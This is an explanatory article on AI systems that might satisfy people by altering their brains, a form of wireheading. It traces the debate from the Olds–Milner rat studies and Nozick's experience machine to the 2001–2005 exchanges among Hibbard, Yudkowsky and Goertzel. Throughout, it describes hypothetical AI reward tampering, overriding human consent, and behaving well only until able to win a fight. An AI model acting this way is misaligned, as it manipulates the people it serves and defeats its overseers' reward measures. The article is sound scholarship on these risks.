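# AI That Satisfies People by Altering Their Brains, and Consent as a Safeguard

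## Satisfaction and getting what one wants: the ideas before 2001

An artificial intelligence (AI) whose goal is to satisfy people can either change the world to suit them or change them so that they are satisfied with the world as it is. The second method troubles AI safety researchers because it might be easier for a machine that understood the brain well enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, described the problem in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and proposed respect for consent as the remedy, but the worry and the philosophical dispute behind it are decades older.

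Suppose a woman is writing a novel and wants it to be good. An AI could read her drafts, show her where the plot drags, and look up what a train ticket cost in 1912. If the help works, she ends up with a good novel and is probably pleased with it. An AI that knew enough about her brain could instead alter it so that a bad novel made her as content as a good one would have.

A *satisfaction goal* is a goal defined by how satisfied people are, whatever they are satisfied with. An AI could meet such a goal for a novelist by helping her write a better book or by altering her brain so that she feels content. By that measure the two are equally good, and altering her brain may even come out ahead, since the quality of the book need not limit her contentment. *Preference fulfilment* means that the world is as a person wants it to be, whether or not the person feels satisfied. If the novelist finishes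 a fine book but doubts it for the rest of her life, she has preference fulfilment without satisfaction, while altering her brain gives her the reverse. The *short-circuit* is meeting a satisfaction goal by changing the person who is to be satisfied instead of the things that person cares about.

Once the AI has altered her, the novelist may no longer want a good novel, in which case the world is exactly as she now wants it. Preference fulfilment therefore counts against the short-circuit only if we go by the wishes she had beforehand, a complication that recurs in later debates. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014) states in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that unless something outside us validates our values, changing them to fit the world is as valid as changing the world to fit them. He adds that people strongly prefer to change the world, but that a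 machine could modify that preference too.

*Consent* here means a person's own willing agreement to a change in her brain or mind. It gives a way to tell cases apart without deciding which set of her wishes to count. Suppose the novelist is such a severe perfectionist that she has burned three finished manuscripts, and she asks the AI to make her easier on her own work. The AI might then make the same change in her brain that it would have made in the short-circuit, but at her request.

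### One word for two failures

Writers on AI often call the short-circuit "wireheading", though they also use the word in another sense. Wireheading originally meant the direct stimulation of a brain's reward centre. In an early science fiction depiction, Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), a man starves to death while a current runs into the pleasure centre of his brain. The entry *Wireheading* on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use, applies the word more broadly to any method of maximising a good feeling directly while failing to achieve what people value.

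Wireheading in an AI usually means that the system treats its own indicator of success as the goal. Yampolskiy takes his example from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. Eurisko rated its own rules by how often they contributed to a good outcome. One rule got a very high rating without contributing anything, because all it did was find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Later in the same list of hazards, Yampolskiy includes a different kind of case, in which machines "wirehead humanity" to be happy with the universe as it is and collect their reward for having made people happy.

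These are separate failures, and a remedy for one doesn't necessarily fix the other. When Eurisko's parasitic rule raised its own rating, the rating became false, but in the novelist's case the indicator may be accurate, because she really is satisfied. Yampolskiy reviews proposals for hiding or hard-wiring an AI's reward function so that the AI cannot edit it. This protection might have stopped the parasitic rule (Lenat's own fix was similar), but it would not help the novelist, since the AI that alters her never touches its own code. The two failures overlap when the indicator is a person. If an AI earns reward whenever she reports being happy, her brain is part of how the reward is measured, so the AI can tamper with the measurement by altering her brain.

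LessWrong's entry mentions consent in passing, when it warns that an AI naively programmed to increase human happiness could devote itself to wireheading people, "possibly without their consent", in preference to every other goal. It adds that an AI with the goal of making people feel love could keep them feeling in love all the time, which is not what people mean when they call love a virtue.

### What the rats were pressing for

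The experiments behind the word began by accident. James Olds and Peter Milner, two psychologists at McGill University in Montreal, had set out to explore a region of the midbrain that controls sleep, as Olds recalled in a 1956 article excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. In the decisive session, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds let a rat with an electrode in its brain roam an open field and used a hand-held button to send it quarter-second trains of current. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock.

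Olds and Milner then ran the controlled version, reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). They gave rats a lever, and each press delivered a brief pulse of current to the septal area, near the middle of the brain, but no food or water. The rats pressed it repeatedly. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a commentary on the paper, the pulses reinforced the pressing at a rate comparable to natural rewards, and Olds and Milner inferred that stimulation there was rewarding in itself.

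The highest response rates come from electrodes in another region, the hypothalamus. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Olds and Milner experiment*, gives thousands of presses an hour for rats that stimulated it. The effect depended on where the electrode was placed. Of 76 electrode sites in one early survey of the rat brain, 36 led the animals to stimulate themselves repeatedly, 11 led them to avoid the current, and the other 29 had no motivational effect. Yampolskiy retells a grimmer version, in which rats cross an electrified grid to reach the lever and lose all interest in food, water and sleep until they die, though he relies on a secondary account for part of it.

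"Positive reinforcement" means only that the animal does more of whatever brings the pulse, but readers soon took it to mean that the animal felt pleasure. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Olds and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain", and Olds later wrote that many considered the stimulated regions to be counterparts of the "good things of life". On that reading, a rat pressing the lever is in bliss, and an AI that wired people up in the same way would at least achieve the goal of satisfying them.

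The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have since given strong reasons to doubt this. They separate *wanting*, the pull that makes an animal pursue something, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. *On the physiology of jouissance* describes the two measurements behind this distinction. Researchers infer liking from a rat's facial reactions to a taste, some of which other species share, and wanting from the effort the rat will put in to get it. Either can change without the other. When experimenters interfered with dopamine, a chemical messenger central to wanting, the rats' pleased reactions to sugar did not change, and in humans, raising dopamine is not enough to produce a feeling of pleasure.

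Wanting and liking also differ in their anatomy. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, attribute wanting to a large, distributed system and liking to a small set of "hedonic hotspots", and they conclude that the classic pleasure electrodes may not have generated pleasure. Berridge's later review, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes the liking circuit as functionally fragile compared with the robust wanting circuit, which may be one reason why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. The standard human example is addiction. As *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* summarises it, people can still want a drug extremely strongly long after it has stopped giving them any pleasure.

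Edmund Rolls disputes this division between wanting and liking. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he calls the dissociation "apparent" and argues that the same specification of a reward accounts both for the work an animal does to get it and for the emotion when it arrives. That would be an efficient arrangement for evolution to produce, and in ordinary life the two do mostly go together. But the point about the rats requires only that compulsive pressing is not by itself proof of pleasure, and addiction is enough to show that without Berridge's full theory.

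An AI that inferred satisfaction from behaviour, such as how often people come back or how hard they resist stopping, could therefore raise its measure by producing wanting without liking. Even someone who thinks only pleasure matters would call this a failure. According to LessWrong's entry, most forms of wireheading now imagined would make a person crave more without making her happy, but there is no reason why a form that produces real pleasure could not exist. If an AI found one, that form would be harder to object to, because the objection would have to rest on something other than neuroscience.

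### The experience machine

The best-known attempt to supply that objection is *The Experience Machine*, a passage from Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In it, you float in a tank while neuropsychologists use electrodes to stimulate your brain, so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time. While you are in the tank, you do not know you are there. Others can plug in as well, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

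Nozick expected his readers to refuse the experience machine, and gave three reasons why they might. We want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has long floated in a tank is brave or kind. And the machine confines us to a reality that people have made. He then imagined two more machines to address these objections. A "transformation machine" could first turn you into whatever sort of person you wished to be, and a "result machine" could produce in the world any result you would have produced. He thought that we would still hold back, and that such devices disturb us because of their "living of our lives for us".

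Nozick returned to the subject in *The Examined Life* (1989) with an example that needs no technology. A man is very satisfied with his life, but the critics and friends who praise his art snicker behind his back, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few of us would wish this life on our own children, however good it feels. The man takes pleasure in these things only because he believes they are real, and Nozick writes that he "wants them to be so". The novelist is in the same situation. Her satisfaction was supposed to be a response to the book, and the short-circuit gives her the satisfaction without the book.

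Nozick thought that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. He explicitly declined to make "getting whatever you desire" the measure, though it is easy to read him as endorsing that standard. His objection would therefore still apply to an AI that removed people's desire for reality. A defender of preference fulfilment would find it harder to object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that some people do want to plug in, and that they would be better off inside the machine if well-being consists of fulfilled desires.

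### Asking people whether they would plug in

Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that pleasure and pain alone determine how good a life is for the person living it. For decades many philosophers treated his thought experiment as a refutation. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) lists more than two dozen who said or implied that it was. When Weijers gave the scenario to first-year students, 66 of 79 preferred reality, as Nozick had guessed his readers would, but philosophers dispute why people have this preference.

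De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected *status quo bias*, an inappropriate preference for things staying as they are. He reversed the story by asking his students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and to say whether they wanted to leave it. If people value reality for its own sake, most should want to leave. Weijers tried to avoid favouring either side with a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, has had nearly all of his best experiences in the machine, and must now settle in one of them. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reran the Boris story but made the two lives on offer equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, returned to a tidied version of the original offer and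 tested how much people's choices depended on family and friends.

| Survey | The choice | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's 1974 offer | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up in a maximum security prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | For Boris, with the machine life far more enjoyable | 77 | 54.5% |
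| Rowland | For Boris, with both lives equally happy | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers (2018) | A tidied version of Nozick's offer | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, with family and friends already in machines of their own | 101 | 68% |

(Rowland gives 82 respondents for Weijers's Boris survey. A note in Weijers's article gives 77, and of the two only 77 yields exactly 54.5 percent.)

De Brigard concluded that the refusal of Nozick's offer is no evidence that people value being in touch with reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds risk aversion as a further explanation. His results do not fully support his conclusion. With 24 students per version, the 50 percent figure has a margin of error of about twenty points either way. Rowland, following Weijers, raises a deeper problem, which is that the reversed story just moves status quo bias to the other side, since the machine is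 now what people are used to. And the gap between the prison and Monaco versions shows that people care a great deal about how pleasant their lives are, which nobody disputed.

The breakdown in Weijers's 2018 slides gives a better idea of the size of the status quo bias. The answers to Nozick's offer and the answers about Boris differ by about 40 percentage points. Splitting Boris's past evenly between machine and reality, the step aimed at status quo bias, accounts for 12 of those points. Deciding for a stranger instead of oneself accounts for another 12, and removing other distractions accounts for 16. The bias therefore looks real, but it explains well under half of the difference. Disbelief also plays a part. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Weijers's data, about a third of those who refused the original offer gave reasons that ignored its terms, such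 as that the machine might break down.

Rowland's survey is the cleanest test of whether reality matters to people at all. With happiness held equal, 73 of 81 people recruited online chose the real life for Boris, and seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the survey severely flawed because respondents could not answer that the two lives are equally good, as a hedonist would want to. Rowland had anticipated this objection. People who thought the choice made no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and only one of the 73 gave that view in their written explanation. That seems a good answer, but the survey cannot show how much reality matters, because even a minor consideration could decide between two equally happy lives.

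Weijers's figures give some idea of how much weight people give to reality. His machine was vastly more enjoyable than reality, yet a little under half of his respondents still chose reality for Boris. Rowland's interpretation, which fits all these results fairly well, is that many people think contact with reality is good for us in itself, but that pleasure is also good for us and matters more, so enough of it can outweigh reality. If he is right, the surveys count against a pure satisfaction goal, because it gives reality no weight. They do not support the idea that nearly everyone would turn down a sufficiently attractive short-circuit.

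The surveys should also be applied to the novelist with caution because Nozick's machine would deceive her into believing that she had written a masterpiece. An AI that merely made her content with a bad book would leave her view of the world intact. A closer parallel to the short-circuit is the pill that Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven substituted for the machine in a 2018 study. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the pill as a separate thought experiment because it changes how a person feels without cutting her off from her surroundings. According to the encyclopedia, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29 percent with the machine to 53 percent with the pill.

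### If pleasure is all that matters

A hedonist can accept all these numbers and still deny that the short-circuit is a failure. If only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it, then the altered novelist, who feels as good about her bad book as she would have felt about a good one, is no worse off than a successful author. If she feels better, she is better off. On this view, the AI has done its job more easily, and people who object that the book is bad are confusing a usual cause of well-being with well-being itself.

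Hedonists also offer explanations of why so many people feel otherwise. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, so even the wish to stay in reality has a hedonistic source. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggested in 2014 that moral judgement influences the comparison. A real novelist contributes something to the world and a deluded one does not, which makes the first life more admirable but not better for the novelist. Philosophical training does not seem to prevent such distortions. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested philosophers on several versions of the scenario and found them only slightly more consistent than lay people. The objection to hedonism also has a logical gap, since the fact that most people value something does not entail that it is valuable. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience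 Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reports that hedonists take the survey evidence to show that there was never a widespread intuition against them.

This shows that the experience machine is not a decisive argument against hedonism, but it does not establish that hedonism is true. Explaining away an intuition provides no evidence for the opposite view. Weijers, who did as much as anyone to discredit Nozick's scenario, concluded that even his own improved version gives no strong reason to accept or reject theories of this kind. Silverstein's claim about motivation is also hard to reconcile with the fact that some people knowingly choose the less pleasant option. An AI designer who relied on hedonism would be risking other people's minds on a disputed theory.

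Even a convinced hedonist has only said what is good for the novelist, not who may bring it about. Nozick's neuropsychologists offer the machine and wait for an answer. Nozick allowed that the machine might be acceptable in limited doses, and he counted choosing freely among the things we want to be real. In Weijers's 2018 survey, 42 percent thought it best for themselves to accept a place in the machine and 58 percent did not. A ban on such machines would frustrate the first group, and compulsory places would override the second. A satisfaction goal gives an AI no reason to distinguish between the two groups, because under that goal a person's refusal is just more dissatisfaction to remove.

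Jack Williamson had imagined this outcome in 1947, seven years before the paper on the rats. In his story "With Folded Hands", an inventor builds robots to serve people and guard them from harm, and they do it so thoroughly that nobody has anything left to do. The robots operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. They operate on the inventor too, and he wakes up cheerful and convinced that he never built such robots. His friend Underhill, who has seen this, assures the robots that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation.

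## 2001 to 2005: disputes over happiness, choice and extrapolated wishes as goals

In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* proposed a *consent veto*, under which an AI may not alter a person's mind without their agreement, however much satisfaction the alteration would produce. In the same year Bill Hibbard, who worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed rewarding superintelligent machines for making people happy, but included no such veto.

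### Rewarding machines for human happiness

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, preferred giving machines values to giving them laws like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. He thought that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent machine searching them for loopholes like a lawyer. Values would instead reinforce some behaviours and discourage others as the machines learned. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the finished recogniser into more complex machines, so that people's happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and their unhappiness discouraged it. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards.

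Hibbard foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, since that raises the average, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He also thought it could be dangerous to build machines that wanted our company. He suggested rewarding them when we want theirs, so that they would attract people without forcing themselves on anyone. But a machine rewarded for being wanted can still earn more reward by changing what people want.

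The same column describes a deliberate alteration of minds. Hibbard expected people to eventually move their minds into machines, and he proposed that these machines have a hard-wired love of all humans, which would gradually make the people who moved into them unlearn their selfish emotions. He asked whether people would choose superintelligence and an indefinite life span on that condition. People could therefore decline the change, an option he did not attach to the reward for happiness.

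Yudkowsky objected to happiness as the goal in December 2002, on his email list SL4. In a message to Hibbard (2002), he asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, and how the design would recover from such a mistake by its programmers. He wrote that "good", as he best understood it, consists of people getting what they want, however they choose to define it, which is preference fulfilment. Hibbard (2002) had argued earlier that day that a well-built machine would have a model of the world and could therefore reason about long-term happiness. That would make the machine better at pursuing happiness, but it does not address Yudkowsky's objection that people might want something else.

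### The exchange of May 2003

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which criticized on four points Yudkowsky's theory of *Friendliness*, his word for an AI's benevolence towards people. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). Yudkowsky (2003) answered each point the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, and Hibbard (2003) replied in the same thread on 11 May.

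| Hibbard's criticism | Yudkowsky's answer | Hibbard's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and governments will build AIs that serve profit or power, so safety needs a political movement and regulation. | Few people want to destroy the world on purpose. The danger is that someone does it by accident. | Without such a movement, unsafe AI is certain. Governments already regulate nuclear plants. |
| The guidelines leave "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so builders can define them to suit themselves. | True. The 2001 text is "confessedly incomplete". | Rigorous standards can come only from the values the AI starts with. |
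| Only a superintelligent AI could work out what Friendliness is, and nothing specifies the values that guide it until then. | A young AI should not act in the world, or should do as its programmer says. The theory does still need an account of how to teach it. | To learn what Friendliness is, the AI will need access to large numbers of people. It should start from simple measures of happiness. |
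| Bayesian reasoning, which updates beliefs by the rules of probability, is not enough for intelligence without reinforcement learning. | Reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. | In the evolution of brains, learning came before reasoning. |

Hibbard's strongest criticism was about the undefined terms. Yudkowsky conceded the gap and said he was working on it. The criticism also applies to a consent veto, since builders who are free to define "good" as they like could do the same with "consent". A few days later, another member of the list raised a problem with Hibbard's own starting point that none of the four points had addressed.

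Durant Schoon (2003) warned on 14 May that if a machine followed Hibbard's rule literally, "bliss-bots" might invade everyone's brains and act on their serotonin. He regarded happiness as a signal that a person has achieved a goal, not as the goal itself. Hibbard (2003) agreed that this is true of people, but added that happiness plays a different role for the AI, which values observing that signal. He thought that this linked the AI's values to human values. However, the link holds only while people's happiness depends on whether they are getting what they value, and an AI that can act directly on brains can break that dependence.

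Hibbard responded to the worry about bliss-bots by arguing that brain chemicals give short-term but not long-term happiness, and that an intelligent AI would learn this. He also believed that rewards for human happiness would keep people "in the loop", because the AI would have no motive to design a successor that ignored them. As an example of the good that might follow, he wrote in a message of 26 May 2003 that the AI would learn that tolerant people are happier than intolerant ones and would promote tolerance. Most readers would welcome that change, but the same reasoning supports any change in people's values that makes them happier, and it does not require the AI to ask them first.

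Yudkowsky had challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that a government could enforce, and on 29 May Hibbard (2003) drafted one. It would require any learning machine above a certain computing power, perhaps 10^15 operations per second, to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. An algorithm that experts in human behaviour had trained on faces, voices and body language would measure that happiness. Hibbard ended by calling for "the consent of the governed", meaning public control over the building of AI. That kind of consent would not have protected individuals, because a majority could approve a machine that then altered people who had refused.

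In a reply the same day, quoted in Hibbard's answer (2003), Yudkowsky objected that "euphoride", apparently an imaginary bliss drug, would satisfy the proposed goal, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He added that the AI would appear to work properly as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the resulting fight.

### Smiling faces and satisfied people

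The mannequins and the drug call for different remedies. An AI that fills the world with mannequins has a faulty recogniser, which counts smiling objects as happy people. The AI in Yudkowsky's better-known version, which is trained to make humans smile and covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces, has the same fault. Nobody there is happy, and a recogniser that could tell people from pictures would detect that.

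Hibbard made this reply in 2006, when Yudkowsky used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter. Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* quotes it. Hibbard argued that by the time people can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which "will certainly not be fooled" by pictures. Yudkowsky answered that the problem is general to machines that learn from labelled examples and rewards, and that one can always appeal to some unspecified better algorithm. Hibbard (2006) responded that Yudkowsky had shown specific failures but not a general problem.

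Hibbard seems right that an accurate recogniser is possible. Yudkowsky has the stronger practical argument, because a recogniser that works on ordinary faces may still fail on objects nobody thought to include in its training, and a powerful machine seeking reward is likely to find them. But they were arguing about accuracy, which would not prevent the case of the drug, because a perfect recogniser would correctly classify the altered novelist as content. Better recognition could make the short-circuit more likely, because once mannequins no longer earn a reward, altering real people may be the easiest method left.

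In a message of 30 May 2003, Hibbard replied that the drug objection describes an unintelligent machine. An intelligent one, he argued, would build a model of the world in which happiness is associated with a loving family, food and shelter, freedom, a meaningful vocation and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. He compared the machine to himself, saying that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but that his model of the world never led him to think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

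This is a reasonable answer to existing drugs, but it is much weaker against an AI that can redesign the brain. Hibbard's list describes what makes people happy with the brains they have now. Family and work make people happy by affecting the brain, and a machine that understood brains could look for other ways to produce the same effect. Taking the long term into account rules out alterations that wear off, but it favours permanent ones. The comparison with his wife is also incomplete, because Hibbard presumably cared about her and what she wanted as well as how happy she sounded, while his machine was to have only her happiness as its reward.

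Hibbard eventually accepted the objection. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he restated the 2008 version of his proposal, which asked machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction", and said it failed because the AI would maximise its reward "by modifying humans" to make them easier to satisfy. He described this as one instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning, which Marcus Hutter had identified in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011. By 2012, Hibbard had moved on to a mathematical design. His concession is convincing because the proposal he gave up already specified long-term satisfaction, the feature he had relied on in 2003.

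Hibbard still called the smiling-faces argument an error and added that his admission had made it moot. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* he also rejected pessimism about whether machines can learn what people value, arguing that people learn this about one another through long acquaintance. One can consistently believe that a machine could recognise human satisfaction perfectly and that nobody should reward it for satisfying people.

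By 2004 Yudkowsky had come to think that a misread reward signal was a more likely cause of disaster than forced happiness. He wrote that an AI rewarded with pictures of smiling humans would kill everyone and make smiley faces, rather than keep everyone happy by force as the robots do in "With Folded Hands". He expected careless builders to fail long before they produced an AI competent enough to satisfy people against their will.

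### Choice as one value among three

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher then developing a system called Novamente, tried to repair the happiness goal by adding other values to it. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he asked what principle should guide AI through a technological change great enough to alter the nature of life and mind. He first considered "Cosmic Hedonism", the instruction to maximise total happiness in the universe, but rejected it because it might lead to a "universal orgasm", a single wave of joy in which minds, intelligence and everything else we know had ceased to exist.

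Goertzel's remedy was to require *growth* as well as joy. He used "growth" to mean an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. A constant state of bliss contains no new patterns, so it doesn't meet this requirement. Since an AI can't always maximise both joy and growth, Goertzel said that in practice it would have to maximise some weighted average of them.

Goertzel admitted that humans are far from maximally happy and that an AI that valued only happiness and growth might well not keep the human race. It could painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones. He therefore added *choice*, the idea that sentient beings should be allowed to decide their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation. Valuing choice gives the AI a reason to help a struggling mind instead of replacing it. The full principle, which he called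 Voluntary Joyous Growth, is to maximise happiness, growth and choice.

An AI could treat choice either as a limit on what it may do or as a value to trade against the other two. Goertzel wrote that free choice for all is "not an absolute commandment", partly because people's wills conflict. His principle has no official formula, but the weighting he describes amounts to something like this:

*score = a × happiness + b × growth + c × choice*

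Suppose the novelist refuses to have her brain altered. Overriding her reduces choice, which lowers the AI's score by *c* times the reduction, but the score still rises if the alteration adds enough happiness and growth. With all three weights set at 1, an override that removes 10 units of choice raises the score if it adds 11 units of happiness and growth combined. The growth term doesn't necessarily protect her, because an altered novelist who quickly writes many bad books may still be adding patterns to the universe. A higher *c* means an override must add more happiness or growth to raise the score, but an AI that gets better at producing happiness may eventually add enough. A consent veto would block the override regardless of how much happiness and growth it added.

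Goertzel's rule for conflicts makes the novelist's position worse. When two beings want incompatible things, the AI should side with the one whose choice leads to greater happiness and growth overall. If the novelist's family wants her altered and she does not, the rule gives her refusal no special weight, even though the brain is hers. Elsewhere Goertzel says that the choices of individual humans will be "respected and figured into the equation". "Respected" suggests a limit on what the AI may do, but a choice that is "figured into the equation" can be outweighed.

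Goertzel considered a version called "Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism", in which choice comes first and the AI consults joy and growth only to settle conflicts. He objected that if every mind decided to live alone in a simulated world and play video games, no conflicts would arise, and all of them could remain unhappy and stagnant forever. Anyone who thinks that people are entitled to refuse improvement will accept this possibility as a consequence of that right, but Goertzel preferred to let the AI balance joy, growth and choice flexibly.

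Goertzel also criticised Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should learn to be "humane", meaning what we as humans wish we were. He pointed out that most people think belief in God is a good part of human nature, so an AI built on that idea would have to adopt the belief, which he thought undesirable. One could instead ask what people would wish if they were wiser, but then somebody has to define "wiser". Three months later Yudkowsky published an attempt to define it.

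### From consent to extrapolated wishes

According to a summary of *Creating Friendly AI* by a writer who signs as Alex_Altair, the 2001 text assumed that a Friendly AI should aim at "volition-based Friendliness", which emphasizes individual volition. Yudkowsky (2004) updated that part of the theory in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, keeping the word "volition" but no longer using it for anything a person has actually agreed to.

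He explained the new meaning with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that the diamond is in box A, so he decides to ask for that box. His *volition* is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want under better conditions, in this case if they knew one more fact.

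Yudkowsky planned to do this for all of humanity, with much larger improvements. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together", so it would also model how they would influence one another. It would act on the wishes that agree, or *cohere*. Coherence depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a firm preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60 percent.

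The improvements can include changes of character. In another example, Fred hates a man named Steve and wants to kill him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI models Fred with less hatred, finds that this Fred would be horrified at the plan, and leaves the murder out of his volition. This resembles the short-circuit because the AI changes what a mind wants, but it changes only a model of Fred, and in a way the real Fred already wishes to change.

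Actual consent has a much smaller role than in 2001. Yudkowsky wrote that a person's present decision "does count for something", but the extrapolation may override it if her future self would be horrified by it. For example, a novelist who asks for contentment might not get it if a wiser version of her would regret the request. If she refuses contentment, she is still only one of the billions of people whose wishes the AI combines. He expected people's direct votes to take over as they grew wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

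Yudkowsky would not have allowed people to override one another's choices on the basis of extrapolated wishes. When a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, "that settles it", because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere for someone else's good. He thought a superintelligence needed different precautions. Carrying out a disastrous wish after a warning seemed to him hardly better than murder, even if the person insisted on it. Whether a superintelligence should be treated differently depends on how reliably it can extrapolate, and Yudkowsky said he would not trust any design until he had seen it work.

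He also didn't want to start by giving each individual control over her own case. He argued that humanity could later move from a collective procedure to an individual one but could never move back, so any mistake in the rules for dealing with conflicts would be permanent. For instance, an AI that followed the present wishes of infants might turn them into something other than human adults, because infants don't want to become adults. He suspected that most people, on reflection, would keep a world in which people can sometimes affect one another without consent. Under his proposal, individuals would have a consent veto only if humanity's extrapolated wishes included one.

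Some features of the plan would make an unwanted alteration less likely. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be slower to act on a "yes" than on a "no", and to require more agreement for imposing a specific future than for preventing one. But in the same document he reclassified his rules about agreement as features of a pleasant future society that the starting procedure might or might not contain. He also considered a "Last Judge", one person who would review the predicted outcome and decide whether the AI could proceed. He was unsure whether the theory needed such a judge, and he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, since many people in 1800 would have rejected the America of 2000.

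### An AI that changes the people it consults

The plan begins by examining the people who are alive when the AI starts, which gives some protection against the short-circuit. If the standard is what the unaltered novelist would want on reflection, altering her does not help the AI meet it, because her later contentment does not change what she would have wanted beforehand. Hibbard's machine, by contrast, was rewarded according to how people felt after it had acted.

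The protection weakens once the AI looks ahead. Yudkowsky also wanted it to search the future for things that people would regret and change course in advance: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". But the AI is one of the main causes of that future, so what it should do depends on what people will come to want, which depends in turn on what it does. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing that he was "still pondering the order-of-evaluation problem" to keep the calculation from becoming an infinite recursion. Even if the calculation ends, an AI that predicts how people will feel after it has altered them will find no regret, because a successful alteration removes it.

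The plan also has the AI ask whether Fred wants a desire counted before counting it, which could help. If the novelist would have rejected an artificial contentment with bad novels before the AI influenced her, that contentment would fail the test. But the test works only if the AI asks the person as she was before that influence, and the 2004 text does not require this.

### Hibbard's second critique

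In December 2005 Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, called the new plan an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken". He repeated his complaint that Yudkowsky neglected politics, and he asked what values would guide the AI while it was still developing the ability to extrapolate. He doubted that humanity's wishes would converge. He also objected to a "final" state of human history, although Yudkowsky had presented his procedure as a starting point that humanity could replace. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI's goal would stay the same as it rewrote itself. In response, Hibbard invoked Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but the theorem doesn't show that this particular statement is one of them.

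Hibbard argued that prediction belongs to intelligence in general, not to a theory of friendliness. Without it, Yudkowsky's plan becomes similar to his own, which was to recognise happiness, combine it across all people, give heavy weight to the future and learn what produces it. But the two plans differ in the case of the altered novelist. Hibbard's machine would count her future happiness in favour of the alteration, while Yudkowsky's would base the decision on whether she would have wanted it. Hibbard himself named another difference, that he wanted people and the AI to keep interacting instead of relying on a calculation made in advance. That would let the AI's values change as people's did, but it would also give the AI a continuing opportunity to shape the people who supplied its reward.

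Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency for mocking the idea that a machine could recognise happiness, yet writing "If we scream, the rules change", as though his own machine would have no trouble recognising a scream. Hibbard was right that both designs need an AI that reads people accurately and that Yudkowsky had not explained how to get one. But the two designs use the reading differently. If an AI treats a scream as evidence that people object, silencing them does not remove the objection, whereas an AI rewarded for the absence of screams can earn its reward by silencing people. Yudkowsky returned to the recognition of happiness in the 2006 dispute and defended his criticism as a general one about learning from examples and rewards.

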